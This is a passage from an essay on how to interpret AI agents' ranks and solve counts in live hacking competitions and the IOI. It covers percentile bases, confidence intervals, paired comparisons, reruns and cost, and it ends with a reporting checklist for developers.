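*The CTF scene is dead* argues that a team can run one agent per task, as Macaulay and colleagues did, for an hour before any person begins. In an open online event, a team's rank then depends on its willingness and money to run agents at least as much as on its security skill. OtterSec makes the same complaint when it calls CTFs "pay-to-win". Macaulay and colleagues cite a report that one team spent about $8,000 on model credits at a single European event in October 2025.

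The author also reports that many strong teams now play less or not at all. If so, removing every AI user from a scoreboard would still not recover the old human field, because the people who preferred to work unaided may not have entered.

The field's results may still be useful. *CTFs and AI* found that AI did not help all teams equally. For one Ph0wn task, one team reported that AI had solved it automatically, while three said it had not helped at all. Fewer than 30% of respondents had a paid AI account, so heavy spending may be less common at smaller events. A field that uses AI is also a good baseline for some purposes. For example, a company deciding whether to let an agent work alone may want to compare it with professionals using their normal tools.

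Those are good reasons to keep holding open events, but they don't justify claiming that an AI beat a given share of unaided people. At RITSEC, the organizers had banned AI and looked hard for it, and they still disqualified 28 of the 36 top teams. An online event with no ban and no checks gives a researcher even less reason to call the field human. Its results can support a comparison with "the teams that entered", but those teams' tools will be different a few months later.

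### Designs that keep a human comparison

The most reliable design is a supervised room where competitors use computers that the organizer provides and controls. School olympiads already work this way, so students' IMO scores remain a sound human baseline even when nobody can verify the AI's conditions. This setup is harder to arrange at a CTF, where players want their own tools and can use a phone to bypass the venue's network. *CTFs and AI* mentions cost as another objection to lending laptops. Organizers could limit the cost by supervising only a sample of teams or, as OtterSec suggests for live contests without AI, by holding short rounds in which players share their screens.

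The AI has to attempt the same tasks as the people, which rules out the popular defense of writing tasks that agents can't attempt. The three tasks that AI failed to solve at Insomni'hack included a game on a physical console and a task that required players to manipulate the organizers in person. Such tasks keep a contest interesting for people, but they can't show whether an agent is better or worse than a person at finding flaws in software.

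Separate scoreboards without prizes are a cheaper option, and work best when the organizer defines the permitted AI use precisely, gives both groups the same tasks and publishes both sets of results. They still depend on honesty, so researchers should describe the no-AI group as "teams that declared no AI use" rather than as human. In 2026 NorthSec, another Canadian contest, had players report AI use with each flag they submitted. Players could still lie, and many solves combine human and AI work, but the reports would at least show which tasks the field mostly solved by hand.

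Organizers can also allow AI and record how people use it. At their campus CTF, Tang and colleagues gave 41 of the 95 participants an assistant that saved every conversation, and collected 2,299 messages. Many teams had said they would work cooperatively with the assistant, but Tang and colleagues could see from the log that these teams began handing it whole tasks under time pressure. The log covers one assistant and fewer than half of the participants, so it documents AI use well for part of the comparison group but not for the rest.

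Finally, researchers can recruit people who have not read the solutions to attempt the tasks under observation, either during the event or soon after it. The researchers would have to pay these people, an expense that entering a public competition was supposed to avoid.

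## What a rank or a solve count can support

Even if the tasks were new, nothing leaked, the agent worked alone and the other teams were human, "20th place" or "19 of 20 solved" describes only one weekend's performance. Whether such a result supports a claim about ability, like "better than 95% of hackers", depends on who counts as a competitor, how much luck was involved and what the developer left out.

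### Who counts in a percentile

CAI's 20th place at AI vs. Humans was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one task. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's 859th place was in the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved at least one task. Petrov and Volkov give both kinds of percentage in the body of their paper, but they rely on the more flattering kind, which counts all registered teams, when they conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans.

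Of the 7,270 teams ranked below CAI at Cyber Apocalypse, 4,135 (57%) solved nothing. Some tried and failed, but others probably signed up and never opened a task. Counting them makes any active team look good. A single solve was enough to place a team in the top 39% of registered teams at AI vs. Humans and in the top half at Cyber Apocalypse.

A percentile based only on the teams that scored understates an entrant's performance, because it leaves out teams that tried and failed. The fairest base is the number of teams that attempted a task, but organizers seldom publish it. Hack The Box published it for NeuroGrid's human-only track, where 50th place would be in the top 4% of the 1,337 registered teams, the top 5% of the 958 that attempted a task, or the top 11% of the 441 that completed one.

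Cyber Apocalypse also ranked teams rather than individuals. Its 8,129 teams had 18,369 players, or about 2.3 each, so "90% of humans" should read "90% of registered teams".

### How far one solve moves a rank

At AI vs. Humans, the 14 teams in places 20 to 33, including CAI, each solved 19 tasks and were separated only by speed. If a person had secretly supplied one of CAI's solves, CAI would have had 18 without that help and placed 33rd or lower, behind the other 13 teams. Its rank would have dropped from the top 13% of scoring teams to the top 21% at best.

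The gaps were similar further down the ranking. Cyagent placed 34th with 18 solves, while the two agents with 14 solves placed 65th and 66th, a difference of about eight places per solve.

Rankings from short events can also put agents in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues calculated where each of their six combinations of model and scaffold would have placed in five live CTFs. At CubeCTF, which had only 16 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the D-CIPHER scaffold would have come 90th and GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA 163rd. But over all five events, the GPT-4.1 combination solved almost twice as many tasks as the Claude one.

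A developer can check how fragile a rank is by removing the most doubtful solve, then the two most doubtful, and looking up the system's new place each time. This check needs only the final scoreboard.

### The uncertainty in 19 of 20

Solve counts are less erratic than ranks, but 20 tasks are a small sample. If the organizers had written 20 other tasks of the same kind, an agent that solved 19 might have solved 17. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the score.

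The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed success rate. For 19 solves out of 20, it gives 85% to 105%, though a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results. Even with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian method instead.

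If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 19 of 20, the middle of the interval is 87.7% and the margin is 11.4 points on either side.

| Result | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four best agents at AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| React&Plan and Project S1ngularity at AI vs. Humans | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
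| CAI at Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 22% to 45% |
| Hypothetical agent with no solves | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. Organizers don't choose tasks at random, and Palisade deliberately limited AI vs. Humans to two categories at a moderate difficulty. The interval of 76% to 99% therefore applies, at best, to similar cryptography and reverse engineering tasks, not to hacking in general. It also accounts only for chance, so a leak or a hint could make the whole interval too high.

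The formula also assumes that, for an agent of a given ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. This fails when tasks build on each other. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's makers count 30 of 77 flags, while Palisade counts 20 of 62 tasks. Both counts can be right, because some tasks had several flags. But an agent that has found the first flag in a task is more likely to find the next, so an interval that treats the 77 flags as independent would be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small samples of related tasks, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals.

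### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The intervals for 19 and 14 solves overlap, but this doesn't settle whether one agent is better. The agents attempted the same tasks, so it makes more sense to compare them task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, explains that models tend to score low on the same questions. A paired comparison removes this shared variation, which leaves less noise in the estimated difference between the agents.

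AI vs. Humans allows such a comparison even without a table of every agent's solves. All the AI entries failed the same task, so the agents with 19 solves must have solved the other 19, and an agent with 14 solves can have solved only tasks from that set. The two differ on five tasks, all solved by the stronger agent.

If the agents were equally good, each of those five tasks would have been equally likely to favor either one. The chance that all five would favor the same agent is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives 9%. So even a gap of five solves out of 20 narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. No result can meet that threshold unless the two agents differ on at least six tasks.

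The four agents that solved 19 tasks all solved the same ones, so their ranks of 20, 21, 30 and 33 reflect only how soon they finished.

Comparing a whole field of agents requires a further correction for the number of comparisons. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false difference on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends accounting for both the number of comparisons and the pairing of results by question.

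### Anthropic's seven competitions

A single result may be unusually good or bad, and readers can't tell which unless the developer publishes its other results. Anthropic lists all seven competitions it had entered by June 2025, including those in which Claude solved nothing.

| Competition in 2025 | Tasks solved | Place | Share of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western regional defense contest, qualifier | – | 10th of 28 | Top 36% |
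| picoCTF | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 | Top 3% |
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 | Top 19% |
| Western regional defense contest, regional round | – | 6th of 9 | Top 67% |
| PlaidCTF | 0 | None | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | None | – |
| Airbnb's invitational contest | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | Top 22% |

Anthropic says that Claude often placed in the top 25%. By these figures, it did so three times out of seven. A reader who saw only those three results would have concluded that Claude could compete in almost any contest, but within a few weeks of those results it failed every task at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier.

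Claude's scores of zero show that the tasks were too hard for it at the time, but not whether it came close to solving any of them. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

The picoCTF result is the hardest to interpret because its 32 solves combine two approaches. Anthropic published a graph showing when a researcher was working through the chat website and when Claude had its own tools, but the solve count and the 297th place reflect what Anthropic's staff and Claude achieved together in ten days, so neither can be attributed to a single agent.

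The defense contests were not quite equal either. In the regional round, only the student teams had to protect physical equipment, such as vulnerable security cameras, because the organizers' setup was too difficult to reproduce for Claude. In the qualifier, Claude performed worse because Anthropic had accidentally given it an outdated version of a tool.

For AI vs. Humans, Anthropic shifted Claude's solve times to correct for its 32-minute late start, which raised its rank from 30th to 22nd. This is a reasonable way to estimate the agent's speed. But Anthropic adds that Claude would then have been first among the AI teams, which is hard to reconcile with Palisade's table, where CAI is 20th and Palisade's Claude Code 21st. The correction was also applied only to Claude, though some human teams probably started late too. Anthropic was right to publish the official rank beside the adjusted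 one, and the official rank is the one to quote.

### Ranks taken before the end

At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. The early rank shows that Claude solved the easier tasks very quickly, and the final rank shows how it compared once people had had time to work on the rest.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI, also report two ranks for each of CAI's five events in 2025. They attribute the lower final ranks to planned pauses.

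| Event | Highest rank | Final rank | Time CAI was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 6th, at 3 hours | 21st | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd, at 3 hours | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1st, at 7 to 8 hours | 6th | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st | 24 hours |
| NeuroGrid | 1st, from 6 hours | 1st | 48 hours |

CAI's final rank of 859th at Cyber Apocalypse probably understates what it could have done in five days. Its early rank of 22nd may overstate it, because many human teams had barely begun. Nobody knows where CAI would have finished if it had kept running.

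Dragos gives some idea, because CAI ran for much longer there. It led at hours seven and eight and reached 18,900 points shortly after hour 20. It then made no progress for almost four hours, until its makers stopped it halfway through the event. Three of the five teams that finished above it had 19,900 points, and the 1,000-point difference is the value of "Moot Force", one of two tasks CAI had failed to solve. The other two teams also had 18,900 points. More running time would have helped CAI only if it could have solved a task it was already stuck on. Yet the paper lists "Rank #1 at Dragos OT" among its main results.

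Its speed comparison at Dragos has a similar weakness. The claim that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams comes from comparing its points per hour, up to 10,000 points, with the average for the five teams that finished above it. One of those teams took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, which lowered the average. Over five and a half hours, CAI beat the fastest of the five to that mark by less than ten minutes, or about 3%.

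CAI entered Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64, so solutions could have been leaking for seven weeks. It scored 11,500 of 16,000 points in 60 hours, with breaks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum in about 80 hours. But it scored 8,700 points in the first 30 hours and only 2,800 in the next 30. At the slower rate, the remaining points would have taken another 48 hours. The estimate also assumes that CAI could solve every remaining task, and it had not solved every task at Dragos.

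Counts from different events are also hard to compare. The paper presents CAI's rise from 19 flags in three hours at AI vs. Humans to 30 in three hours at Cyber Apocalypse as evidence of rapid improvement. The number of tasks it solved rose from 19 to 20. CAI solved 95% of the tasks at the first event and 32% at the second, which was larger and less convenient for agents. These comparisons don't show whether CAI improved in the week between the events.

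NeuroGrid is CAI's strongest result because CAI took the lead at hour six and kept it to the end. The main doubt about this result is how much people helped, rather than when CAI's makers took the measurement.

### Luck in a single run

Even a final rank comes from one run, and the same agent can do better or worse on the same tasks in another run. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that competed in a four-hour contest at Florida State University in November 2025, for which more than 30 teams registered. The agent won with 215 points, ahead of two human teams with 205 and 200. Its 26 solves averaged about eight points each, so it won by little more than the value of one average solve.

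Hugglestone and colleagues also tested the system on 15 other tasks, three times under each of four sets of instructions. On five of the tasks, runs under identical conditions had different outcomes. If the live tasks were similarly unpredictable, a second run could easily have finished third. They therefore say that their win demonstrates feasibility rather than superiority over human experts. Nobody can repeat the run exactly, because the model is no longer available.

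The best example of a live result with reruns comes from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 of 600 points during the contest, while the best student scored 498.27. They later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems, and it scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of 521.7.

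The reruns differed by up to 51 points, more than the live system's lead of 37. In the worst one, the system would have finished just behind the best student. These scores support the claim that the system performs at about the level of the best student or above, and they show that first place was not guaranteed. They don't give the exact odds for the live system, because the reruns used the general version, not the one that competed.

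Rerunning an agent doesn't remove all the luck from its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the test contains only a sample of possible questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of two single runs can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. Together, pairing results by question and averaging over several runs lower this threshold to between two and four points. A CTF with 20 tasks would still be a small sample of tasks even if the agent ran a hundred times.

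Luck also affects the human scores, and there is no good way to measure how much, because people remember the tasks and can't attempt them again as if they were new. The student who won the IOI might not have won with a different set of problems.

### Several entries, many copies and the bill

Developers can also get a better score by luck if they enter several agents and report only the best. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, it will solve 14 on average, but the best of five such entries will solve about 16. Palisade published the results of all five of its own entries at its two events, including one that solved two of 62 tasks. Readers need such a list to tell whether a result is typical or the best of many.

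Several copies of one agent within an entry can share the work, and their scores add up. If each of 20 tasks takes an agent ten minutes, one copy needs 200 minutes to finish them all, and 20 copies need ten. The number of solves and the model fees are the same, but the entry with 20 copies ranks higher at an event that breaks ties by speed. Anthropic suggests that running one copy per task might have made Claude even faster at AI vs. Humans. Running copies in parallel is a legitimate advantage of software, but readers need to know the number of copies to interpret the rank.

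Computing power can also raise the score. During the IOI, the NVIDIA system used up to 760 of the company's processors. It could write as many as 1,800 candidate programs for each problem and choose the 50 that the rules let it submit. The system kept to the students' limits on time and submissions but used far more computing power. Ficek and colleagues disclose this and say that the result is not an equal-resource comparison with the students. They also call the run unofficial and unsupervised.

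The CAI paper gives less information about cost, although it criticizes Anthropic and Google for omitting such figures. It says that CAI's method lowers the price of a billion tokens (the units of text that models process) from $5,940 to $119, but this is a projection, not the bill for any of the five events. The projection also treats CAI's main model as free because Alias Robotics sells unlimited use of it by subscription, even though someone still has to pay for the computers that run it.

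### Running agents off the scoreboard

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving agents the tasks from a live event without entering the agents in the competition. Tang and colleagues did this at their campus CTF with twelve combinations of scaffold and model, three of which would have placed in the top five. Adding up the paper's average costs for each task category gives the approximate fees.

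| Scaffold and model | Solved of 17 | Points | Hypothetical place | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4,900 | 2nd | $95 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | 3rd | $57 |
| Proprietary agent, Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | 5th | $420 |

The totals calculated from the averages by difficulty differ by up to a fifth, but either way the Opus entry cost several times as much as the others and solved fewer tasks. A scoreboard would have shown only the points. In the table, second and third place are 300 points apart, which is the value of one easy task. For 12 tasks solved out of 17, the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate is 47% to 87%.

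Tang and colleagues also published how many human teams solved each task. Of these teams, 63% solved the cryptography task that people found easiest, but only a third of the agents did. On a logic task, 44% of the teams and 92% of the agents succeeded. A team and an agent with the same solve count can therefore have quite different abilities. But these percentages don't show whether agents in general are better or worse than people at a task, because the agents' results depend on how many weak models the researchers included. Four of the twelve agents used Claude Haiku 3.5, and none of those four solved more than three tasks.

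Researchers could use this design to run each agent many times and measure the variation, but Tang and colleagues used repetition to raise the scores. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task, with a larger budget each time. For Claude Code, they also tried six versions of the prompt and reported the best. These choices help show what an agent can do, but they make the hypothetical places somewhat generous.

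The best agent reached its 4,900 points after about four hours of running time, according to the paper, but its average times imply almost 15 hours for all 17 tasks. It presumably spent most of the remaining time on tasks it failed.

Researchers can also run the agents after the event. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data science competition in October 2025 in which 29 teams, all free to use AI, made successful submissions. The researchers later put AI-only systems through the same scoring process and calculated where each would have ranked. Testing afterward leaves time for repeated runs, but researchers have to keep the agents from finding solutions published after the competition closed.

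When a run is off the scoreboard, nobody outside the research team sees the score appear, so it is easier to discard a bad run. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering the agents and the number of attempts before the event.

### A reporting checklist

Someone who publishes a live result should state:

1. The final rank, and how many teams registered, attempted a task and scored.
2. The number of tasks solved, with a Wilson interval and a list of which tasks they were.
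3. When the agent started and stopped. Any earlier rank needs its hour beside it, and any recalculated rank needs the official one.
4. Every agent the developer entered and every event it tried, including those with no solves.
5. The models, the scaffold, the number of copies running at once and the number of attempts per task.
6. The total cost, including failed attempts and computing on the developer's own machines.
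7. What people did after the start, and how anyone checked this for each solve.
8. Any known leaks, and the rules on AI use for the human teams.
9. How far the rank would fall without the most doubtful solves.
10. The results of all repeated runs, not just the best.

Most of this fits in a short table, and a developer already has nearly all of it. The second item is especially valuable because it lets others make paired comparisons the developer didn't think of.

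How much a result supports depends on which of these facts are available:

| Evidence | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| A final rank, with the size of the field | This entry placed here among the teams that took part |
| Correct answers, with a full account of the help, attempts and cost | People and software working in this way can solve these tasks at this price |
| Independent evidence that nobody helped and nothing leaked | The agent can solve these tasks by itself |
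| The same tasks, attempted by people under supervision | The agent outscored this share of these people under the stated conditions |
| Several runs on the same tasks, with all results reported | The agent typically scores in this range on these tasks |
| Task-by-task results for two agents, with enough differences between them | One agent is better than the other at tasks like these |
| Several events chosen in advance, with all results reported | The agent usually performs at this level in this kind of competition |

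The claims can be combined when there is evidence for each. The NVIDIA result at the IOI, for example, has supervised students and repeated runs, but no independent evidence about how the system worked. No row supports the claim that an agent is better than professionals at real security work, where nobody has planted a flaw and guaranteed that it can be found.
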